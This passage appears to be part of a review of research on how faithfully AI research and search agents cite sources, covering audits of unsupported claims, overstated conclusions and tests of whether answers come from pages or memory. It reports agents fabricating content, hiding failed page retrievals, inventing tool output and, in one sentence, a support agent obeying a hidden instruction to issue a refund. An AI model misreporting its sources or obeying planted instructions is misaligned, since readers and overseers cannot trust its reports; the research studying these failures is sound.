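Users usually want the right answer, and a model that can give it without searching saves them time. On this view, a test that rejects such an answer underrates the agent by penalizing useful knowledge.

Strict tests can also reject reasonable inferences. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may give too little credit to answers that combine evidence with common sense, and that their lists may miss valid evidence. Their judges sometimes disagreed about what counts as evidence. In one case, a human annotator and a GPT judge accepted an answer based on search results, while two other judges required the city's own alerts page.

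An answer from memory, even a correct one, does not complete a task that requires the agent to find the answer and show the evidence. Nam and colleagues point out that their tasks ask for prices, availability and visual details, which a model cannot confirm from its training. Even if a remembered price is still correct, it may soon change.

Scoring also affects how developers build agents. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong or empty one scores 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right then adds *p* to the expected score, so the best strategy is never to admit that the search failed. If an answer also needs evidence to score, an unsupported guess gains nothing.

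The reply is convincing for current or site-specific facts, and for any test meant to measure browsing, but weaker for settled facts. Reporting task success and grounded success separately, as Nam and colleagues do, works in both cases, because a correct answer from memory still counts toward task success. Outside a competition, an agent that meets a captcha can also say that it could not open the page and give the remembered answer, labelled as such, which is better than guessing or submitting nothing.

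## How often do research reports say more than their sources support?

Audits of research reports estimate the share of claims that lack support or of citations that fail to provide it. Most check the report against the pages it cites, so they measure whether readers can confirm the report from its links. Measuring whether its claims are traceable would require checking them against the log of pages the agent visited.

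### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE* (2026), audited products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and You.com as they stood on 27 August 2025. They asked 303 questions, 168 on contested issues and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. For each answer, a program extracts the statements, downloads the listed sources and fills in two tables, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation matrix *C*, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support matrix *F*, a cell is 1 if a judge decides that the source supports the statement. Then:

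> citation accuracy = cells that are 1 in both *C* and *F* ÷ cells that are 1 in *C*
>
> unsupported statements = relevant statements with no 1 in their row of *F* ÷ all relevant statements

The invented museum answer looks like this with both matrices in one table:

| Claim | Museum | Council report | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened in 1987 | cited, supports | – | – |
| 2. 12,000 visitors a year | cited | supports | – |
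| 3. Lens weighs two tonnes | – | – | cited, supports |
| 4. Free on Sundays | cited, supports | cited | – |
| 5. Last keeper left in 1979 | – | cited | – |

Three of the six citations lead to a supporting page, so citation accuracy is 50%. Only claim 5 has no support in any column, so 20% of the claims are unsupported. Claim 2 counts as supported even though it cites the wrong page. The method judges each source separately, so a figure calculated from two pages would count as unsupported.

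| System | Sources listed per answer | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 57 | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 4 | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 8 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 33 | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| You.com ARI | 199 | 39.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 14 | 31.4% | 58.9% |

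The paper summarises citation accuracy for research agents as 40–80%. Its text gives 40.3% for Gemini, but the figure in its table is ten percentage points higher.

The last column needs more caution. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, of which 58% were accurate, but if 97.5% of statements were unsupported, the average report would contain less than one supported statement. For three of the seven systems, the shares of unsupported statements and relevant statements add up to exactly 100%, which the definitions don't require. Some of these figures may measure something other than the column heading suggests.

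A cautious tone did not reliably indicate that an answer's sources supported it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted an answer to a contested question as overconfident if it gave only one side and a judge rated its confidence at 5 out of 5. Perplexity's research mode was overconfident in 5.6% of cases and its ordinary search in 81.6%, but citation accuracy was only nine points higher in research mode.

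Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write reports on 130 research questions, then tested separately whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether it supported the sentence's facts. A sentence failed the last test if the page contradicted its facts, didn't contain them or left the judge uncertain. The table shows results for six of the models.

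| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cited working links in at least 94% of cases and relevant pages in at least 80%, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77%. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page will usually find the right topic and may not check whether the page supports the fact. The true support rates are probably somewhat higher, because the checking program sometimes tests a citation against sentences it was not meant to support.

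Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, checked shorter answers on a much larger scale. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models with web search and collected 1.27 million citations. A judge scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully each citing sentence reflected its page, and a 1 or 2 counted as a failure. Of the citations they could check, 30.6% failed. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. Most citing sentences were either fully supported by the page or had no basis in it.

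However, the crawler retrieved only 58.3% of the 396,670 different addresses, and further exclusions left 761,495 of the 1.27 million citations to check. The failure rate across all 1.27 million would be 18% if every unchecked citation were faithful and 58% if they all failed.

Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because their crawler mostly missed forums and question-and-answer sites, which they consider the most problematic sources. This reasoning holds for their separate measure of whether a source suits the subject, which 27.1% of citations failed. It is less convincing for faithfulness, because a sentence can accurately reflect a forum post.

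Models' scores for choosing suitable sources often differed from their scores for representing those sources accurately. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the page in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku's rates were 30.1% and 12.3%. In one case, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all their citations were faithful. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed.

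### Does more searching make reports less accurate?

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two models could make. The table shows the share of citations whose page supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% | 38.0% | 35.5% | 37.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 69.2% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

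The paper describes this as an average drop of about 42%, the mean of a 62-point fall and a 22-point fall. The models' links still worked and led to relevant pages in at least 92% of cases at every depth. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information overwhelms the models when they write the report.

Another explanation is that a report based on 150 tool calls makes more specific claims than one based on two, and specific claims are easier to get wrong. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. By contrast, in the data from Seo and colleagues, answers with more than 20 citations misrepresented the pages they cited slightly less often (28.2%) than answers with one to five (33.7%), although this may only reflect which models cite most.

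### Conclusions that go further than the evidence

The audits so far treat support as a matter of yes or no, or fold it into a pass mark. A report's main conclusions often have some support but not enough. Singha Roy and colleagues call such a claim "smoothed". It draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part of it, and the conclusion is still stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. Their measure, SmoothScore, works as follows:

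1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, with all their qualifications.
2. For each conclusion, a supporting pass reads every cited document and quotes whatever backs the claim.
3. A sceptical pass reads the same documents and quotes whatever contradicts or limits the claim.
4. A model sorts the quotes by topic, so that findings on the same point appear side by side. For example, people preferred the images of a model called Emu3 to those of its rival SDXL, but Emu3 scored lower on an automatic test.
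5. A judge, GPT-5, decides on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the quotes. It may not use outside knowledge or simply count the quotes on each side.

The score from 1 to 5 follows from the size of that change. The examples are shortened from the paper.

| Score | Change needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A layered design for training on hospital data can lower legal and technical risk, but the documents do not show that it removes either |
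| 2 | Add a caveat | A training method that rewards checkable answers will become mainstream (it depends on having a reliable checker) |
| 3 | Change the scope, comparison or certainty | Three ways of saving computation will together keep very large models fast (the sources tested them separately) |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the conclusion | One way of generating images is more promising than another (several cited studies favour the other or a hybrid) |
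| 5 | Replace the conclusion | Prompting a language model beats older machine learning in managing mobile networks (the sources show only that it can beat simple rules) |

Singha Roy and colleagues count a score of 3 or more as material overstatement and 4 or more as severe. They applied the measure to the same systems and 125 questions they used when counting how many cited pages the agents opened. The ranges cover the four question sets.

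| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8–27.4% | 1.2–2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.7–31.6% | 1.9–4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.7–54.0% | 2.7–8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.1–59.5% | 5.4–9.1% |
| DR Tulu | 58.8–68.5% | 7.1–13.1% |
| QUEST | 55.2–73.0% | 11.6–23.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85.0–93.4% | 22.5–35.4% |

These shares are of main conclusions, and overstatement is probably rarer among the plain facts that make up most of a report. The boundary between 2 and 3 is also a matter of judgement. One human annotator gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored 3 or more. That disagreement is too small to explain the gap between Gemini and the two GPT models, at least if the judge treats all systems alike.

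Information overload from too many documents probably isn't why reports overstate their sources. Gemini's reports were the longest and cited the most documents, and systems that cited more documents did tend to overstate more (a rank correlation of 0.37). But among reports by the same system, the correlation was only 0.03.

How often a report overstates its sources seems to depend on how the user words the question. If a user asks which of two approaches is more promising, the question presupposes that one is, and agents often leave out qualifications in order to name it. An agent asked for an overview may instead generalise from one finding to the whole topic.

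### Giving the agent whole documents

Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether reading the cited pages in full reduces overstatement by having Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their own reports on 61 questions. In some versions, the model received the full text of the documents its first report had cited, with web search turned off. In others, it received extra instructions to state the conditions of a result, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger one, avoid conclusive language unless the sources warrant it, and say when the sources don't support a conclusion.

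| Version | Luna: materially overstated | Sonnet 5: materially overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Original report with web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination removed more than half of the overstated claims for both models. Neither change did nearly as much alone, presumably because a model can't report a limitation it hasn't read and may omit one it has. The revised reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals and contained only slightly fewer conclusions.

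One of Luna's original conclusions was that a model learning new tasks should protect old knowledge softly and never freeze it permanently. That conclusion scored 4 because some of the cited studies had successfully frozen parts of a model. The version written with documents and instructions listed freezing among several workable methods and scored 1.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The instructions warn against the same habits that SmoothScore penalises, so part of the gain may come from writing to suit the judge. The study also doesn't show that an agent searching on its own would read the documents in full. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) offers some further support from a much smaller model. It links how faithful its agent's citations are to how much source text the agent sees, though even at best about 42% of the cited claims had no support.

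### Invented content and misplaced numbers

A low support rate doesn't show whether the agent invented a claim or attached a real finding to the wrong source. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines the kinds of failure in about 1,000 reports. Its test set, FINDER, has 100 research tasks that experts expanded with detailed requirements. Five language models and several human experts used the reports to develop DEFT, a list of 14 failure types.

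The most common type of failure was "strategic content fabrication", at 18.95% of the total. It covers terms, methods and references that sound professional but have no factual support. Failing to gather enough outside information came next, at 16.3%, and failing to cross-check important or conflicting information made up 8.7%. These percentages are shares of the failures found, not of all reports or claims. Fabrication tended to occur with poor information gathering, which suggests that some agents fill gaps in their research with plausible text.

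For numbers, misplacement may be a bigger problem than fabrication. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 540 judgements of papers that nine AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the agent's files, but the appropriate source did not support them. A checker who searched those files for the number alone would pass most of the unsupported numbers. The agents were running experiments, so the proportion could differ for web research.

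### Audits of the newest systems

Newer models still overstate what their sources establish. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested GPT-6 Astra and five other current systems on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. The systems could search only for earlier papers, so the questions were still open in the literature available to them. When asked whether someone had already studied a question, the systems often cited a paper and claimed that it answered the question completely or in all but one important part. Of 43 such claims, 34 were wrong because the cited paper differed from the question in several important parts.

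This error rate doesn't apply to citations in general, because close matches are rare for open questions and most claims to have found one will be false. The more informative result is that the models rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims when they checked the cited papers separately. They could therefore recognise most of the overstatements they had made when writing answers.

When asked for a yes or no, Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but also had a larger gap between their judgement and their answers.

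*CompareDR* covers complete reports by current research agents, including ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6. Its evidence scores range from 86 out of 100 for ChatGPT to 40 for Qwen Deep Research, with Claude Research at 70 and Gemini Deep Research at 46. Each score combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the report, and the judge verifies only selected claims, so a score of 86 doesn't mean that the sources support 86% of the claims.

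### Why the rates cannot be ranked against each other

Perplexity's research agent had a citation accuracy of 58.0% in *DeepTRACE* and 5.3% in the FINDER study, which was published only months after the *DeepTRACE* snapshot. The product may have changed, but the tasks and methods also differed. For GPT-5, 79.1% of citations were accurate in research mode and 31.4% in search mode, while 57.7% passed the test by Seo and colleagues.

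The unit of counting alone can turn a low rate into a high one. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, gave four agents the official filings of 30 companies and had them write 1,440 investment memos without web search. The filings contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the 77,272 claims, depending on the agent, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. If each of *n* claims has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is:

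> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a report with 50 claims has a 39% chance of containing at least one error. In practice, errors cluster in some reports. OpenAI's Codex had the highest share of contradicted claims but the lowest share of affected memos, because its errors were concentrated in fewer of them.

Luo and colleagues also counted only contradictions as errors. Another 5% to 11% of the claims were unverified and 27% to 42% were only partly verified, so a stricter audit of the same memos would report a much higher error rate. Unlike most of the other audits, theirs used the documents the agents had received, which makes it closer to a test of traceability.

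| Audit | What it counts | Evidence | What counts as a failure | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations | Each cited page separately | The page does not support the statement | Products of August 2025 |
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence–citation pairs | Each cited page separately | Facts contradicted, missing or uncertain | Up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
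| Seo and colleagues | Citations in short answers | The cited page, if retrievable | Faithfulness of 1 or 2 out of 5 | GPT-5 and its contemporaries |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Main conclusions | All documents the report cites | More than a caveat needed | GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 |
| Luo and colleagues | Financial claims | Filings the agent received | The filings contradict the claim | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
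| Zyskind | Claims that a paper nearly answers a question | The paper | Several important parts differ | GPT-6 Astra and its contemporaries |

Comparing systems within one audit is safer because they answer the same questions and the same judge scores them, but their ranking can still depend on how strict the standard for support is. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) scored medical claims against the passages that models had quoted for them, using a strict and a lenient standard. GPT-5.4 mini's support rate was 62.4% under the strict standard and 99.5% under the lenient one. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than GPT-4.1 mini under the strict standard (44.1% to 36.2%) but lower under the lenient one (83.1% to 87.4%).

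## Did the answer come from a page or from the model's memory?

A supporting passage in the log shows that the model could have taken a claim from a page, but not that it did. In one variation of the lighthouse run, the model had already learned the year 1934 in training and opened the history society's page only to have something to cite. Its log and answer look the same as those of a model that learned the year from the page. A researcher can tell the two cases apart only by changing what the model receives and seeing whether the answer changes, or by examining the computation inside the model.

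A reader who only wants to confirm the year doesn't need to know whether it came from a page or the model's memory, but the difference matters when the two disagree. Walters and colleagues asked models for facts that had recently changed, together with a source. The cited page contradicted 6 of the 694 up-to-date answers and 27 of the 33 outdated ones. Those 27 outdated values must have come from somewhere else, either the model's memory or an old search result.

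### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the model also used the document to produce it. For a statement *s* and a cited document *a*, a faithful citation meets three conditions:

1. The model received *a*.
2. *a* supports *s*.
3. *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

Checking claims against the log can establish only the first two. The third fails in cases like the 1934 example, which Wallat and colleagues call "post-rationalization". Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one about Berlin's nightlife. If it answers from memory, it may still cite the first document, and that citation is correct but unfaithful. It may also cite the nightlife document just because it contains the word "Berlin".

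Nobody can read a causal effect off the text, so the researchers derived consequences that an experiment can test. One is that adding irrelevant material should not move a citation if the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to write cited answers:

1. The model answers a question from five documents, with citations.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document.
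3. The model answers again with the altered document in its input.
4. The researchers count how often it now cites that document for the phrase.

The new answer repeated the phrase in about two thirds of cases. In those cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

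The 57% is therefore the rate at which planted words attracted a citation, although people often misquote it as the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. A citation that moves also doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. Command R+ writes the answer first and then a version with citations, so it could take a fact from one document and then cite another just because the words match.

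Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control:

> attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

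For relevant passages that the original answer had not cited, the attributable rate was 9% to 15% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 2.9% on a set based on other web text. These rates are much lower than 57%, but Khan and Bhuyan used a different model and counted all answers, including those that did not repeat the phrase. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model had cited all of these passages before the planting and cited 79% to 90% of them somewhere in its answer afterward, so the high rate does not show that the planting caused the citations.

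Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None of the three cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. The agents were given fixed passages and could not search, so they may behave differently in normal use.

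Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have been following instructions when it cited the altered passage. Their prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and the planted words were in the passage. This explanation is weak in the Ledger case, because the planted fragment breaks off before it names a role.

### Searching or confirming?

The model's memory can affect a web agent's whole search. The agent may guess a candidate answer from memory and use the web mainly to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* calls this "intrinsic knowledge dependence" and looks for it in three ways.

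The simplest check is to take away the model's tools and see whether it can still answer. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp without tools, which was not unusual. Across six models and four tests, the share of questions that a model got right in at least one of four attempts ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, with an average of 38.9%.

Next, the researchers let the agents keep the search tool but deleted all the documents that supported each answer. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents and labels for the supporting ones. The agents found only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The table again shows the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of four attempts.

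| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| **Average** | **26.1%** | **6.2%** |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tools at all.

Finally, the researchers restored the documents and traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning and that no retrieved document had contained. This share rose above 60% later in the runs. When a search returned supporting evidence, it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

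*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents rely on what they already know, use search to confirm it, and break down when they can't.

### Other explanations for the drop

Differences between the prompts could explain part of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2%. Without tools, the models had to answer, and the prompt told them to make their best guess when unsure. The standard search prompt told them to note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that remembered the right answer, found nothing to confirm it and declined to answer would count as a failure. The published results do not separate such cases from wrong answers.

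A similar experiment, *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026), did separate wrong answers from non-answers. It gave twelve agents questions from BrowseComp-Plus and only irrelevant documents. On average, the agents gave a wrong answer in 30% of runs and a right one in 0.4%. In the rest, they said they didn't know (32%), used up their 100 searches (21%) or stopped without a properly marked answer (16%). This shows that a failed search often ends without an answer. However, these agents were mostly smaller and could answer hardly any of the questions from memory, so the result can't show how much of the drop in *LiveBrowseComp* came from agents declining to answer.

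The hard negatives are another possible cause, since a document that fits most of the clues could lead an agent to drop a correct candidate it already had in mind. *LiveBrowseComp* accepts that this happens, but this behavior fits the paper's conclusion poorly, because an agent that drops a correct memory over a misleading page is relying on pages too much.

The evidence about queries is more direct, but guessing a candidate and then checking it is a sensible way to search, and people do it too. If the agent then opens a page that confirms the guess, the answer is traceable, even though the idea came from memory. That is enough for a reader who wants to check the answer, but not for a developer who wants to know whether the agent can discover something new. The measure of evidence use also misses evidence that an agent uses only after more than three rounds.

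According to *LiveBrowseComp*, a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when its search finds no support. But when the goal is traceability, an agent that can't confirm an answer shouldn't present it as a finding, so some of the drop may be desirable.

The experiment shows that these models can produce many of the answers unaided but rarely give them after an unsuccessful search, though it does not show why. A cleaner version would give the same instructions about guessing in both conditions, count refusals separately and leave out the hard negatives.

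### Questions about the last 90 days

The new questions in *LiveBrowseComp* avoid most of these difficulties because models can answer very few of them from memory. The researchers collected recent events from six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and removed the well-known ones. Annotators then wrote multi-step questions, each with at least one step that depended on a recent fact. One question requires the title of an eight-minute documentary from March 2026, based on clues about its theme, its two production companies and the artist who directed and performed in it.

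Three people checked whether older pages could replace all the recent ones. The researchers dropped a question if older pages could, or if any of three other people solved it within 30 minutes. Human searchers eventually solved 31% of the new questions they tried and 30% of the BrowseComp questions.

No agent scored above 43.2% on the new test with search. GLM 5.1 fell from 68.0% on BrowseComp to 33.9% on the new test, while DeepSeek v3.2 fell only from 51.4% to 37.6% and overtook GLM, as would be expected if GLM had benefited more from memory. Overall, the rankings changed only moderately. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new test was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, but with only 11 models that difference could be due to chance.

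Some of the fall in scores may also come from the search service rather than from memory. All the agents used the same service, which may cover new and obscure pages poorly. The questions stay fresh only until developers train models on newer data, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

### Feeding agents false documents

Rousseau and colleagues falsify the evidence instead of removing it. They replace the search tool with a simulator, in which a language model writes one document of about 100 words for each query. The researchers control whether the document is accurate, relevant and from a trustworthy-looking source. One false document describes Claude Debussy as a 17th-century Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord. If an agent still answers correctly when every document is false, its answer is very unlikely to have come from the documents.

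The researchers took 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 200 from HotpotQA, an older set whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The figures below average 11 systems in the row without search and 12 in the other rows.

| What the agent received | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: wrong | BrowseComp-Plus: right | BrowseComp-Plus: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 45% | – | 0.6% | – |
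| Only irrelevant documents | 35% | 29% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Only false documents | 34% | 44% | 0.3% | 41% |

On HotpotQA, agents answered a third of the questions correctly even though every document was false. GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, got 60% right, close to the 66% it got without searching. On BrowseComp-Plus, almost no agent answered any question correctly.

Memory explains much of this contrast, and guessing explains some of it. Many of HotpotQA's comparison questions have only two possible answers. Without search, an agent called Search-R1 got 73% of the comparison questions right but only 21% of the questions that required a chain of facts.

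*LiveBrowseComp* reports that larger models answered 20% to 45% of questions like those in BrowseComp-Plus without tools. This contradicts Rousseau and colleagues' conclusion that BrowseComp-Plus can't be answered without documents because it is too recent for current models to know. The models had four attempts and were told to guess, which helps, but this can't explain scores that high on questions with specific answers. Whether a question requires browsing therefore also depends on the model. Rousseau and colleagues recommend a baseline without search for HotpotQA, and it makes sense to run one for BrowseComp-Plus too whenever a new model comes out.

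Agents also gave more wrong answers with false documents than with irrelevant ones, on both sets of questions. This suggests that they take answers from pages, including false ones. A more direct test would check whether a wrong answer repeats the specific error in the document. If a page falsely gives 1951 as the year the lighthouse got its electric light, an answer of 1951 almost certainly came from the page, while an answer of 1934 probably came from memory.

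### When the browser fails

Tests with a broken browser are simpler to interpret. If the browser returns only errors and the agent still reports what a page contains, the report can't have come from the page. OpenAI tested GPT-5 this way in 2025. It disabled tools such as the browser or made them return error codes, because earlier models had invented information when their tools failed.

A grader has to score an agent's honesty about failing to retrieve a page separately from the accuracy of its answer. If the agent answers from memory and hides the failure, the answer is misleading even if it is correct, as with the agent that encountered a captcha in the WebRetriever Challenge.

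The runs with only irrelevant documents resemble a milder failure, in which search works but returns nothing useful. The systems reacted very differently. These figures combine both sets of questions, and DR Tulu appears twice because Rousseau and colleagues also ran it with its written reasoning switched off.

| System | Right | Wrong | Said it didn't know | Used up its searches | No marked answer |
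|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 31% | 25% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 24% | 5% | 1% | 70% | 0% |
| DR Tulu | 12% | 34% | 4% | 15% | 36% |
| DR Tulu without reasoning | 12% | 74% | 3% | 8% | 3% |
| Search-R1 | 15% | 79% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

None of the documents addressed the question, so even the correct answers can't be traced to them. Search-R1 gave an answer in 94% of its runs and never reported that it had found nothing. GPT-5 mini at high effort answered in only 29%, but mostly because it kept searching until it reached the limit. We don't know how it would have responded if it had been forced to stop earlier.

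### Removing a passage and measuring the effect

The tests so far show how a model tends to behave. To find out where one particular claim came from, a researcher can remove passages from the model's input and measure how much less likely the claim becomes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this systematically:

1. Split the input into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them and have the model calculate the probability *p* that it would write the same claim again.
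3. Repeat this 32 to 256 times with different selections.
4. Fit a formula that predicts *p* from the sentences that were present.

The formula is a weighted sum:

> log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much the sentence contributed to the claim. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, which works because a claim usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 rounds were enough for an input of 98 sentences. The method also finds sentences that the model misread, which a search for supporting passages would miss.

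Suppose the probability that the model writes "1934" for the lighthouse is 95% with the history society's sentence and 2% without it. The answer then depended on the page. If the probability falls only to 93%, the model could have given the year without the page. It may still have taken the year from the page, because removing a passage shows only whether it was necessary. The same problem arises when two pages give the same date. Removing either one changes the probability little, and a weighted sum cannot fully express that either page alone is enough.

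The method needs more computation as the input gets longer. If a research agent writes its report from an input of 100,000 tokens (word fragments), 32 rounds require processing about 3.2 million tokens. The method also requires the probability that the model assigns to a given text, which users of commercial research agents usually can't obtain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on two small open models that received all their documents at once.

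In an agent's run, removing the page from the final input may not be enough. If the agent read "1934" on the page and then typed it into its next query, the year is still there after the page is gone. The researcher has to remove the page at the moment it arrived and let the agent continue from there. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, writes the effect of an event *e* in a run *τ* as:

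> Δ*U*(*e*) = *U*(*τ*) − *U*(*τ* without *e*)

*U* normally measures whether the agent reached its goal. To trace a claim, one could set *U* to 1 if the final answer contains the claim and 0 if it doesn't.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), one such method, was designed to find the step that caused a failure, such as a support agent's decision to obey a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The alternative is to have a language model read the transcript and name the step, but the best accuracy on one benchmark was only about 14%. According to the survey, the method also compares combinations of events to find events that duplicate each other or matter only together.

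Replaying takes a lot of computation, because every removal requires a new run from that point on. The results can also be hard to interpret on the live web. Without the history society's page, the agent might find 1934 on another site, and the page would then seem to have made no difference. A researcher would have to repeat the replay several times and prevent the agent from finding substitute pages.

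*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides a run into the user's messages and the agent's thoughts, tool calls, observations and stored memories to estimate how each contributed to an action. Knowledge from training is not one of these components, so it can only appear indirectly, as whatever part of the action they don't explain.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal values can follow a page's influence while the model computes an answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a technique called the "logit lens" estimates which words the model would predict at each layer.

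Walters and colleagues used this and a related technique to study footballers who had changed clubs. One prompt stated that Anthony Gordon plays for Newcastle and included a newer page that named Barcelona. When Qwen3-8B wrongly gave the old club, the new club had ranked higher at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, the old club ranked higher throughout.

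A page can therefore affect the computation without determining the answer. However, the experiment doesn't isolate memory, because the prompt stated the old club. The researchers also only observed the internal values, and would have to change them to show that they cause the answer.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, did change them, in order to study how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

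For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the model's decision to cite the document depended heavily on whether the document also mentioned Uganda. Changing the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important. This suggests that the model decides whether to cite partly by matching names, in a process separate from the one that produces the answer. If so, a citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

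The researchers adjusted the strength of these parts of the model and confirmed that they affect citing. Strengthening them restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones. On questions that required several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%, so the mechanism explains little about more complicated answers.

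Both studies used short factual answers and models far smaller than those behind commercial research agents. The methods also require the model's weights, so only the developer can apply them to a closed model.

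## At which step does the link between answer and source break?

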